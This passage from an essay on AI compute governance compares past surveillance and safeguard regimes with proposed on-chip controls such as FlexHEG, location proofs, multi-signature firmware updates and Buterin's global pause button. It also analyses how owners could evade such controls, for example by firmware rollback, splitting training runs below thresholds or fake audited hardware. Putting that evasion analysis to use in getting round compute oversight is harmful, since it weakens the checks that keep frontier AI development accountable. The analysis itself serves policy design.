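The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the White House promised that officials could recover a user's key only with legal authorization. As a further limit, two agencies would each store half of every key.

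According to a chronology by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the agencies were the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department. This gave less protection than it appeared to, because both answered to the president. The administration also planned from the start to go beyond telephones. The history *A Milestone in Encryption Control* says that later devices would also have encrypted computer communications.

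The administration formally adopted the Clipper chip in February 1994, but hardly anyone bought it, and the proposal had failed by 1996. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* lists the critics' objections. They asked why criminals would use encryption that the government had announced it could break, and why the industry should pay for special hardware when ordinary software could soon do the job. They also distrusted the secret cipher and worried about the security of the stored keys. AT&T's Clipper telephone cost more than $1,000. The government was the only major customer, and most of the telephones it bought sat unopened for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

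Clipper shows that opposition can succeed before the equipment is in use. But the chip failed largely because it was voluntary and people could encrypt their calls and messages in other ways. Companies that want to train a frontier model have fewer alternatives. If Nvidia built licence checks into every new chip, most developers would probably accept them, as overseas neoclouds have accepted Fleet Intelligence.

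CALEA, which passed in the same year that the government adopted Clipper, was compulsory, but it does not require telephone companies to decrypt messages that customers have encrypted with their own keys. This limit remained when the law was extended to the internet in 2005. A police agency could persuade the FCC to treat a broadband company as a telephone company, but the company still could not decrypt a message without the key.

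### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

Nuclear inspections resemble compute monitoring more than telephone surveillance does, because inspectors watch a few large facilities and a scarce material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Until the 1990s the agency mostly checked material that governments had declared, at places they had agreed to open.

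After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of the work took place at Tuwaitha, where the IAEA had regularly checked declared material. The agency already had the right to request special inspections of undeclared sites, but it had almost never used it. When it requested one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A power that exists in the rules but is rarely used may be hard to use when officials need it.

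The IAEA began some improvements under its existing legal authority, such as testing dust at declared sites for traces of secret work, but others required new authority. In May 1997 its governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard agreement that each country can choose to sign. A country that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit many more places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force.

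This was tightening rather than expansion, because governments had seen a real failure, negotiated the new powers openly and kept the original purpose. But they took six years after the discovery to agree on the text, and individual countries took longer to sign and ratify it. The largest training runs take only months, so a similar process would be too slow to help during an AI emergency, though it could prepare for the next one.

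Because the Additional Protocol is voluntary, Iran could also stop applying it. Iran signed it in December 2003, after its secret nuclear facilities were exposed, and applied it without ratifying it. It stopped in February 2006 when the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, resumed in January 2016 under a deal that lifted sanctions, and stopped again in February 2021 under a law its parliament had passed two months earlier. Ordinary safeguards continued, but inspectors lost track of how many enrichment centrifuges Iran was making. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Uranium at that level needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency the following month.

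A country's right to refuse strongly limits abuse by inspectors. But it also weakens the insurance that monitoring provides most where the danger is greatest, because a government with something to hide has the most reason to leave. A country could leave an international system this way, though an AI company could not leave a national one.

### How the six compare

The table compares the cases on four points that also matter for compute monitoring.

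| System | Who held the data | Did the change need new engineering? | Was it secret? | Did a court or legislature reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA | Telephone and internet companies | Yes, in the companies' networks | No | No; a court upheld the 2005 extension |
| Section 215 | Telephone companies, then also the NSA | Very little | Yes, for seven years | Yes; a court found it unauthorized and Congress banned it |
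| TraceTogether | Users' phones, then the government | No | The government did not disclose it for nine months | Partly; parliament limited police use |
| Exposure notifications | Users' phones | It would have needed changes by Apple and Google | No expansion | Nothing to reverse |
| Clipper | Two agencies would have held the keys | It would have needed new chips | No expansion, though the cipher was secret | Neither; buyers rejected it |
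| Nuclear safeguards | Governments and the IAEA | Some, but mainly new legal authority | No | Iran's parliament did, for Iran |

All three expansions gave officials access to information that a company or government already held or could easily obtain. By contrast, no one could use the exposure-notification system to list who had met whom. This suggests that it matters a good deal whether sensitive data exists in a usable form, not only whether officials have promised to leave it alone. A register of large training runs would be fairly easy to put to new uses, since anyone with access can read it, but it contains much less information than a telephone company's records.

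Expansion was more visible when it required new engineering. Under Section 215 and in Singapore, officials could act without new equipment, and the public found out later. CALEA required work throughout the telephone industry, so its opponents learned of each step in time to object, and twice went to court. They still mostly lost. The long lead time of new chips should likewise delay expansion and give opponents warning, but it won't necessarily let them stop it.

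Monitoring that officials built with new equipment has also lasted longer. Congress ended bulk collection of telephone records nine years after the secret court first allowed it, and Singapore restricted police access within a month of the disclosure. Internet wiretapping has continued for more than two decades, even after Salt Typhoon. This fits the earlier point that governments can repeal reporting rules more easily than they can remove installed controls, though three cases are too few to establish it. Police also use wiretaps routinely, whereas the NSA had found little use for its telephone records, and that might explain why wiretapping has lasted longer as much as the equipment does.

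Secrecy seems to have let expansions last longer before anyone could challenge them. The judges who approved bulk collection heard no opposing lawyer, and their interpretation of the law did not last long once other courts and the public could examine it. But the FCC extended CALEA openly, and the extension stood because the FCC had a plausible legal argument and the court accepted it.

### What a small sample can show

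These cases cannot show how often monitoring systems expand badly, because journalists and scholars write about scandals and seldom about a register that officials used as intended for thirty years. Suppose 10 out of 100 systems expand badly, and 80 per cent of those become famous, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. That would produce 8 famous failures and 4 or 5 famous successes. Someone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that nearly two-thirds of systems expand badly, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

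The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it omits expansions that are still secret. A researcher who compiled this list in 2012 would probably have described Section 215 as a limited power that required a judge's approval. Nobody knows how many current systems have also been secretly expanded.

Compute rules have a short and mixed record. The 2023 American order was repealed, and Lu notes that a Californian bill with a compute threshold was vetoed. California then passed a lighter law in 2025 that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. But the remote-access rule of November 2026 and Nvidia's demands on neoclouds both extended earlier controls. The 2023 order also ended too early for its reporting system to build up a large staff or regular users. CALEA was nearly eleven years old when the FCC extended it to the internet, an age that a compute register begun in 2023 would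 not have reached until 2034.

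## Caps built into the chip

Apple and Google's exposure notifications stayed limited to their original purpose largely because nobody had a table linking the codes to people. Engineers could try to build similar limits into AI chips. Such a cap restricts what the equipment can do, so it would still restrain an official who ignored the law or had obtained a secret reinterpretation of it. Most of the detailed proposals come from the study that introduced FlexHEG, the tamper-proof unit whose guarantee processor can watch or block an AI chip's work. The device could be designed to keep sensitive data from leaving it, to have no means of enforcement, to always allow certain uses, or to reject certain new rules.

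### Answers instead of data

FlexHEG devices could certify that a training run stayed below a threshold such as 10^26 operations without revealing the exact number. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how the chips could count the operations themselves. Each chip counts its own operations and attaches the count to any result it sends to another chip. It keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data, so that no operations are counted twice. With a single running total, if one chip performed 2,000 operations and passed its result to a second, which performed 1,000 more and sent the result back, the first chip would add 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of 3,000. For a million chips, the log of these entries takes up only about 30 megabytes. When training ends, a guarantee processor adds up the entries, compares the sum with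 the threshold and signs a statement that the training run was above or below it.

Location checks can also be made less revealing. Normally a landmark server times the chip's reply to estimate how far away the chip is. Petrie and colleagues suggest having the chip time the landmark's reply instead, so that it can work out its own position and certify only that it is in an allowed area. If the landmark does the timing, the chip could obscure its distance by replying late on purpose. For example, a chip in Johor could prove to a server in Singapore that it is not in Shenzhen by stretching the round trip to 15 milliseconds. That would show only that the chip is within 2,250 kilometres, which rules out Shenzhen but does not reveal the chip's city or even its country. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) seeks a stronger guarantee from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove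 a statement without revealing anything else. One possible use is to prove that a chip is working in an American data centre without revealing which one.

An agency that never receives the details cannot later search them for a new purpose, pass them to the police or lose them to hackers. Sometimes its evidence is no weaker as a result. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give signal-delay checks and on-site inspections the same high rating for effectiveness, but class only the inspections as invasive. They add that delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

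However, officials could combine small answers to learn much more. If they can choose the threshold, they can ask whether a run used more than 10^25 operations, then raise or lower the figure based on the answer. Starting from a range of 10^24 to 10^26, ten such questions would give the number to within half a per cent. *Security without Dystopia*, an essay on how to limit monitoring systems, proposes a "query budget" to restrict how many questions officials may ask, and filters to restrict what they may ask about. On a chip, though, the budget would probably be a number in the firmware, and an update could raise it.

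A chip also cannot compute the answer to some questions, such as whether a model is safe. Petrie and colleagues accept that an inspector might then have to read detailed records, perhaps in a controlled room from which nobody can take copies. A developer could also give true but misleading answers. For example, it could build a system from many separately trained parts, each below the threshold, and the chips might not detect that the parts belonged together. After one such case, officials would have a reasonable argument for demanding the full logs.

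In some designs, a chip stops working unless it can confirm that it is near an approved landmark. If the chip's signals identify it, the landmark's operator can shut down a particular company's chips by ignoring their signals. Anonymous signals would prevent this, because the operator could not tell whose chips sent them. But Petrie and colleagues concede that an authority could refuse to answer anonymous signals, which would force every owner to give up either anonymity or the use of the chips. They suggest letting chips accept landmarks run by several states, so that no state could cut them off alone.

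Finally, data stored on a device can still be collected later. Singapore's contact-tracing codes stayed on people's phones until officials asked for them, and new firmware could likewise send a chip's log to an agency. A stricter design would delete the log as soon as the chip had signed its answer, but then nobody could use it to investigate a suspected lie.

### Proof without enforcement

A verification-only device can sign statements about its work but cannot block any of it. Its firmware never expires, and the owner decides whether to install updates. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that voluntary updates are enough for verification, because each signed statement identifies the rules it refers to. An agency that adopts new rules can stop accepting statements about the old ones.

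With a verification-only device, nobody can stop a company's chips remotely, even with stolen keys. Officials also have to ask the owner for each proof. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the FlexHEG study, the owner therefore knows what they want and can refuse, for instance because the demand is illegal. The company could then challenge it in court.

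But a government can make refusal a crime, or give permits only to firms that comply. Petrie and colleagues are right that a verification-only device would not itself give states new coercive powers, but its proofs would make their existing powers more useful. Today, a developer that must tell the government whether it trained a model on certain documents can lie. A FlexHEG device could record a digital fingerprint of all the training data, and the owner could show that it had left nothing out by accounting for the whole capacity of its chips. A repressive government could then require every developer to prove that its models had never been trained on banned books, and treat a refusal as an admission.

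The device also cannot stop an owner who does not mind getting caught. Within one country, the police can go to the data centre. Between countries, proofs deter cheating only if a cheat expects to lose by it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models this choice for two rival states. Let the agreement be worth 1 to each state and winning an unrestrained race be worth *W*. Let *d* be the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first state to cheat wins the race if it does not. Losing is worth nothing. Cheating then pays only if

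*W*(1 − *d*)*p* > 1

If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 per cent, cheating is worthwhile only if *p* is above 74 per cent. Quick detection keeps *p* closer to 50 per cent, because the other state can start racing too. But if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. Nobody can measure *W* or *d*, so the model cannot predict whether a real agreement would last. It does show that an agreement relying on verification alone is fragile when winning is worth a lot. If the agreement broke down, every chip could be used for forbidden work the same day.

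Owners could add some enforcement themselves. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks its own chips into a set of rules that it cannot cancel for a fixed period. Two rival companies could each bar training runs above a certain size for six months and check that the other had done the same. No outsider would need a key to their chips. However, a government that could order companies to make such commitments would gain much of the control that a verification-only design is meant to prevent. A strict verification-only design would therefore have to leave out the locking function.

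### A permanent floor

A device that enforces rules could still guarantee some uses. When its licence or ruleset expired, it would fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of shutting down. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a "bill of rights", because no authority could take away the kinds of computing it allows.

One proposal would allow any work on a sufficiently small cluster. A device would have to confirm which other chips it was connected to, and that the cluster's outside link was too slow for the cluster to join a larger one. O'Gara and colleagues describe a related design called a fixed set, in which chips can exchange data quickly only with partners authorized in advance. The permitted size could roughly match what criminals can already assemble from consumer chips, since a lower limit would burden honest users without stopping criminals.

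On larger clusters, the baseline could allow workloads that an authority had signed as safe, such as running a particular medical model with its safeguards in place. The authority could never withdraw this approval. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips serving the public might then need no licence, and that only people developing new models would apply for one.

A floor like this would address much of the fear of turnkey tyranny. If a government refused to renew an opposition party's licence, the party could still run any small model, or a large one from the approved list. Hospitals could also keep using approved models if the licensing server failed.

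Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. A company with 40,000 chips would keep the equivalent of 400, while a clinic with eight would keep less than a tenth of one. A floor set as a fixed number of chips, rather than a percentage, would protect the clinic much better.

Any mistakes in a permanent rule are also permanent. If the check on cluster size has a bug, nobody can force owners to install a fix, because a baseline that officials could rewrite at will would not protect anyone, and owners who exploit the bug will not install the fix voluntarily.

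Even without a bug, a floor that is safe today may not stay safe. Suppose the baseline allows clusters of 512 chips, each as fast as an H100. On the assumptions used earlier, such a cluster would need about 21 years for a run of 10^26 operations. But if better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, then three years from now the same cluster could train an equally able model in about nine months.

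Owners might also combine clusters. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose training machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes, to show how little communication some training methods need. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could carry data between supposedly separate clusters. About 80 clusters of 512 chips would match the 40,000 chips that could complete a 10^26 run in three months, though slow links would probably waste some of their computing power.

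Approved workloads carry a similar risk, because people may discover how to misuse a model long after officials approve it. A cautious government might therefore approve very little and set the cluster size very low, which would be almost the same as having no floor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects a baseline to be very difficult to build into early devices and suggests adding one later. Whoever controls updates would then have to limit power they already held.

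### Limits on future rules

These guarantees are worth little if an update can remove them. David Dalrymple, who devised FlexHEG and is one of Petrie's co-authors, originally wanted to prevent such updates. In this first design, every chip would enforce an internationally agreed ruleset by itself. It would send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know its owner or location. The ruleset would also restrict later rulesets, so that no future government could add a duty to report.

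Petrie, Dalrymple and colleagues concluded that making a device reject forbidden updates is most likely infeasible, at least for early versions. The device would have to detect such an update, so engineers would need a formal language that could define "phoning home" (sending information back to an authority) precisely enough for a machine to check.

A simple ban on chips contacting government servers would be easy to evade. For example, an update could make a chip stop working unless its owner entered a new code every week, and the government could give codes only to owners who had filed a report. Owners would then have to report even though the chip never contacted the government.

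Such checks also have a mathematical limit. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions this as a possible problem for checking AI workloads, and the same limit applies to checking updates. Designers could accept only updates written in a language simple enough to analyse, but a simpler language would let the rules address fewer new dangers.

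The firmware that checks updates would itself have to be impossible to update, because otherwise officials could remove the restriction by replacing that firmware. It would therefore have to be right from the start, and experience with secure hardware is discouraging. Ansari gives the example of SGX, a protected area in some Intel processors, where researchers repeatedly found weaknesses. Intel dealt with several of them through updates, which would not be possible with permanent firmware.

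Even if the engineering were perfect, those who set the first ruleset would have to agree to bind themselves, and Petrie and colleagues see little guarantee that they would. A government that wants the option to tighten monitoring later has reason to refuse. It might still accept some limits to win over foreign buyers who fear a kill switch.

The promised complete privacy was also impractical because nobody could fully trust the tamper protection on early devices. Inspectors would have to examine some of them, and would need a register of owners and locations to find the devices.

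A chip whose rules can only be loosened would be easier to build. Designers could get nearly the same effect by never forcing updates, because owners would install only the ones that loosened the rules. But officials could then never tighten the rules on existing chips, so the first ruleset would have to be strict enough for any later emergency.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a case where this might be acceptable. After a major AI incident, new chips would at first block all workloads above a moderate size, and governments would add exceptions as they learned which ones were safe. These limits would start strict and be loosened over time, the opposite of light monitoring that can be tightened. Petrie and colleagues think that using the devices for verification and perhaps binding commitments, without forced updates, would best preserve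 the spirit of Dalrymple's design.

### What exists today

In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms into four levels of readiness: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), requiring research and development, and speculative. The ratings cover monitoring and control mechanisms rather than caps, so the table matches each cap with a mechanism it would depend on.

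| Cap | Mechanism it depends on | Ansari's rating of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse location answers | Signal-delay checks | Near-term in software; research needed for strong tamper resistance |
| Yes-or-no answers about training | Counting operations on the chip; FlexHEG claims | Research needed |
| Verification without enforcement | Signed statements by the chip | Near-term with commercial security features; research needed to resist a hostile state |
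| Small clusters always allowed | Limits on connections between chips | Speculative on the chip; near-term for external limits on cluster size |
| Approved workloads always allowed | Private proof of what a chip is running | Research needed |
| Restrictions on future rulesets | A checkable language and a permanent firmware layer | Not rated |

Location checks have advanced since then, but Nvidia's tool estimates where each chip is. A more private version that gives only a yes or no has not yet reached the market.

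Verification without enforcement is closest to current practice. An H100 can already sign statements about its own firmware, and it does not need a government licence to run. Nvidia might be able to lift this cap on enforcement, though, by adding a licence check through a firmware update.

An owner could also cheat by proving to an inspector that a chip had the latest firmware, then reinstalling an older version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough to prevent this, so new chips may be necessary.

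### Repairs can remove the cap

Any complicated device will need security fixes, which normally arrive as signed updates. Whoever can sign a fix can usually also sign an update that sends out the log, adds a licence check or lowers the floor. A device that could not be updated would keep its cap, but also every flaw that thieves or cheating owners discovered.

Designers could make one part of the firmware permanent and let the rest change. The permanent part would have to outlast the cryptography it relied on. If a future quantum computer could forge the signatures a chip accepts, an attacker could replace the rest of the firmware. Ansari notes that when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, owners have to replace the hardware.

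A cap is harder to remove when the chip lacks the hardware needed to exceed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests delivering licences through data diodes, links that carry data only one way. No firmware update could make a chip send its log out through such a link. An agency that wanted even a yes-or-no answer from the chip would need another route, such as a visit by an inspector.

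A verification-only device could also leave out the means of blocking work. In the standard FlexHEG design, the chip's data passes through the guarantee processor, so new firmware could make the processor block it. A processor that received only a copy of the data could not do this, but its proofs would probably be weaker because it could not encrypt or sign outgoing data.

### Checking that the cap is there

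Owners will trust a cap only if they can check that their chips contain it. When China accused Nvidia of putting a back door in the H20, Nvidia's denial did not settle the matter, partly because outsiders could not inspect the whole design. The FlexHEG study therefore proposes an open-source guarantee processor, perhaps based on an existing public design such as OpenTitan. Experts could search the design for hidden functions, then take finished chips apart to check that they match it.

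Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If someone had altered 1 per cent of the chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip 95 per cent of the time. If someone had altered only four chips out of 40,000, the same sample would miss all of them 97 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore protects well against a back door in a whole production run, provided the laboratory can recognize it, but does little to protect a company that an intelligence service has singled out.

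Simpler checks are easier to fool. A chip with malicious hardware could sign a false statement about its own firmware, and labels prove little. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. A dishonest supplier could similarly deceive an owner with a chip that only looked like the audited design.

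Openness can also make the monitoring less effective. Some methods recognize a forbidden workload by its general pattern of activity, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that they work much better when cheaters do not know the details. But users cannot audit a secret check, so a system with fully auditable caps would have to rely on other methods.

### The next generation of chips

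Even a hard cap limits only the chips that contain it. Petrie and colleagues point out that any state able to make AI chips could gradually leave a FlexHEG agreement by producing chips without the device. A government could get rid of a cap in the same way, by requiring a different design for new chips, without the consent of anyone who holds keys to the old ones. Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act would let officials require improved security mechanisms on newly exported chips.

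Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for replacing older chips at the frontier applies here too, so opponents would have time to resist. But once the new chips arrived, the cap would quickly matter less. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, as assumed earlier, capped chips would supply at most an eighth of the total after three years. The protection would last longest for people who need little computing power. A clinic could use its capped chips until they broke, while a company at the frontier would have to buy the new ones or fall behind.

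Officials could also put pressure on people who kept their old chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how updated devices could withhold advanced models from any device that lacked the latest safeguards. This is meant to introduce the safeguards without forcing anyone to update, but a government could use the same method against a cap, since owners who kept their old chips, and the guarantees that came with them, would have to give up the newest models.

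## Dividing the power to tighten among several parties

Whoever can sign new firmware for a chip can remove most of the caps built into it, and usually only the chip's designer can do this on today's AI chips. FlexHEG devices could divide this power through k-of-n approval, in which a change takes effect only if at least *k* of *n* named parties sign it. Officials could still tighten the monitoring in an emergency, but only if people outside their office agreed.

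### How a chip counts signatures

Each party holds a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature for a file, but anyone with the public key can check that signature. The chip stores the public keys of all the authorized parties, along with the number *k*. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets out in a few lines of code what happens when an update arrives with a list of signatures:

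1. The chip computes a hash of the new firmware, a 256-bit fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. It takes the signatures in turn and skips any from a party that is not on its list.
3. It skips any further signature from a party it has already counted.
4. It uses the party's public key to check that the signature matches the fingerprint, and counts the party if it does.
5. It accepts the update once it has counted *k* parties, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

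One party therefore can't approve an update by signing it three times, and nobody can collect signatures for a harmless update and attach them to a harmful one. But the chip only counts signatures and doesn't check whether there is an emergency. It also doesn't check dates, so a signed update stays valid until the chip has installed a later version. So if the parties sign a strict ruleset in advance and lock it in a safe, whoever opens the safe can use it.

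An update can also change the approval rule, because the new firmware can contain a different list of parties or a different *k*. This is useful if a party loses its key or a new member joins. But if three of five signatures are enough, three parties could sign an update that removes the other two or lets any single party act alone from then on.

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some updates than for others. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while a smaller majority could change a settings file within a fixed range. For example, three signatures out of five might be enough to set the licence period anywhere between 7 and 90 days, while any other change would need all five. A chip can check that a number lies between 7 and 90 much more easily than it can judge what a new rule would do. A legislature could set such a range before a crisis to limit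 how far officials may tighten the system during one.

A fixed list of parties would prevent a majority from expelling the rest, but the parties could not switch to new keys if the old ones were destroyed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip whose circuits permanently contain the public keys it accepts. If someone destroyed all the matching private keys, nobody could ever license those chips again. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the private keys in several places.

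### An example with five key-holders

Suppose a country gives one key each to its AI regulator, a court, the national auditor, the chip's designer and a civil-liberties body. In a real emergency, each has an 80 per cent chance of signing. If officials ask without good reason, each still has a 20 per cent chance of signing, perhaps because of pressure or bad information. These figures are illustrative.

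If each party signs with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least *k* signatures is the sum of *C*(5, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)⁵⁻ⁱ for every *i* from *k* to 5, where *C*(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* parties from five. For three signatures in a real emergency, this is 20.5 + 41.0 + 32.8, or about 94 per cent. The last two columns of the table show the results if all five parties follow the same lead half the time and decide separately the other half. The shared lead is assumed to be right 80 per cent of the time.

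| Signatures required | Justified request passes | Unjustified request passes | Justified, with a shared lead half the time | Unjustified, with a shared lead half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 6% | 87% | 13% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.7% | 77% | 10% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 56% | 10% |

If the parties judge independently, the three-signature rule approves more justified requests and fewer unjustified ones than a single official with the same judgement, who would approve 80 per cent of justified requests and 20 per cent of unjustified ones. Requiring a fourth signature makes abuse about nine times less likely, but the rule then fails in a quarter of real emergencies. Requiring a fifth more than halves the chance of acting in an emergency and prevents little further abuse.

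Officials can also ask more than once. If they make one unjustified request a year for ten years, and the parties consider each one afresh, the chance that at least one passes is 45 per cent with three signatures, 7 per cent with four and 0.3 per cent with five. That is a good reason to require four signatures rather than three. But the 80 per cent also has to cover practical problems, such as a party that nobody can reach at night. If one party is out of reach, all the others must sign under a four-signature rule, and the chance of approval falls to 41 per cent, compared with 82 per cent under a three-signature rule.

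Extra signatures are much less useful when the key-holders all follow the same lead. Requiring five signatures instead of three then lowers the chance of approval in a real emergency by 31 percentage points, while reducing abuse only from 13 to 10 per cent. Key-holders would often follow the same lead, because in a crisis they might all rely on one secret briefing from the agency that wants the change. Similarly, the judges who approved the bulk collection of American telephone records heard only the government's side.

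Dividing the power protects even less if several parties take orders from the same person. If three of the five answer to one president, the president can meet a three-signature rule alone, and an unjustified request passes 20 per cent of the time, as it would with a single official. The two agencies that were to hold the Clipper chip's keys both answered to the president.

### Buterin's pause button

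Vitalik Buterin's essay *d/acc* (2025) proposes a more drastic system, with shared keys, for slowing AI down without giving any single organization control over it. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin had warned that putting all the power over AI into one organization would create a "Big Brother from which there is no escape".

Buterin would rather rely on liability law, which makes people pay for the damage their AI systems do. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, to gain time to prepare. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which must have no military ties. The same signatures would work on every device,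 so the three bodies could stop all the hardware or none of it. Consumer devices would be exempt. The chip could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can secretly alter.

The hardware would have to receive signatures but would not have to send anything. The three bodies could therefore pause AI without knowing who was training what, though inspectors would need to randomly check that the hardware contained the trusted chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a "pause button", but one that would stop only training runs above a compute threshold. This would disrupt everyone else much less, but someone or something would have to measure each owner's work.

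A 90 per cent cut would not be possible for years. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, as assumed earlier, hardware with the trusted chip would supply 90 per cent of the total about 3.3 years after it became standard, and 99 per cent after 6.6 years. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap with holes in it, since he expects a task possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. He still supports the idea, and in March 2026 he called it a better approach than Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal to stop AI data centres (Basu, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*).

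### Why nobody could get an exemption

Buterin thinks that if a superintelligent AI causes a disaster, a military will most likely be responsible. Governments usually exempt their armed forces, and companies that work closely with them, from safety rules, and they could write the same exemptions into a shutdown order. They could not do this if chips needed a signature that works on every device. To keep its army's chips running, a government would have to persuade all three bodies to sign, which would keep its rivals' chips running too.

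Petrie's off-switch, by contrast, would let the licence issuer refuse one company and serve all the others. Each chip contains thousands of small security blocks. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the issuer, and the licence the issuer returns is valid only for that number. With 1,000 blocks per chip, a cluster of 40,000 chips would need 40 million licences at every renewal.

Individual licences also let the issuer bargain with each owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a renewal could depend on the chip reporting its activity or its location. Under Buterin's design, every owner receives the same signature, so nobody could impose such a condition on one of them. This is probably the best argument for the design, and it applies whether the owner is a newspaper, an opposition party or an army.

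His argument about militaries is weaker, because a government could exempt its military by ordering chips made without the trusted component, or made to accept a different set of keys. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key, but this would also let the signers stop some batches and not others. Buterin suggests random inspections, which would work in a commercial data centre, but a military could keep the inspectors out.

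A universal signature also has drawbacks as insurance. Smuggled chips keep running, because a smuggler can copy the signature from any public source. The three bodies could stop one dangerous training run only by also stopping the same kind of chip in hospitals and banks. They would probably hesitate to do that if the danger came from a single company.

Buterin also argues that people would strongly resist extending the scheme to consumer devices because going online every week would be a nuisance. That seems doubtful, since most phones and laptops are online every day and could fetch a signature without the owner noticing. Voters would have a better reason to object if a pause would switch off their own phones.

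### What happens when nobody signs

The scheme stops the hardware whenever a signature is missing, whatever the reason. Suppose each of the three bodies fails to sign in 0.1 per cent of weeks, because of a technical fault, a strike or a lost key, and the failures are independent. A year needs 3 × 52 = 156 signatures, and the chance of getting them all is 0.999¹⁵⁶, or 86 per cent. All the hardware would therefore stop at least once in about 14 per cent of years, and the chance of at least one stop in ten years would be 79 per cent. A stop might last only a few hours, until the late signature arrived, but it would affect the whole world at once.

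If the bodies signed weekly but each set of signatures lasted two weeks, the hardware would stop by accident only after two failed weeks in a row, which would happen in about one year in 2,000. However, a deliberate pause could then take two weeks to begin. Petrie likewise suggests that licences should last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by satellite link or on a physical storage device.

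Deliberate refusals are a bigger problem. If the hardware needs all three signatures to keep running, any one body can stop it. A system that needs *k* of *n* signatures to keep running stops after *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. The table applies the earlier odds to three bodies, each refusing to sign 80 per cent of the time when a pause is justified and 20 per cent of the time when someone presses for an unjustified one.

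| Signatures needed to keep running | Refusals that stop the hardware | Justified pause happens | Unjustified pause happens | Years with an accidental stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 (Buterin's proposal) | 1 | 99% | 49% | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 90% | 10% | 0.02% |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 51% | 0.8% | Almost none |

Requiring unanimity thus protects owners against abuse when chips run by default and signatures tighten the rules, but it lets any one signer stop the chips when they need signatures to keep running. On these numbers, requiring two of three signatures would give up little of the protection in an emergency, make unjustified pauses much rarer and almost eliminate accidents. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a version in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough to keep chips running, so all of those states would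 have to agree before anyone's chips stopped.

Ideally, a light monitoring system would run by default, but unwilling owners will install stricter rulesets only if the current ones expire. In the same study's basic design, every major state must sign a new ruleset, while a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current one. States that disagree about new rules can therefore keep the old ones. The chips lock down, or fall back on a baseline ruleset, only if the states also fail to agree on an extension.

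Stopping by default would be less disruptive if it applied only to new frontier training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a system in which several parties must sign before such a run can begin. Without their signatures, new runs would wait while hospitals and banks kept working. Ansari rates this kind of control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. The designers would still have to decide who chooses the signers and what happens when one of them does not respond.

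### Secret deals among the signers

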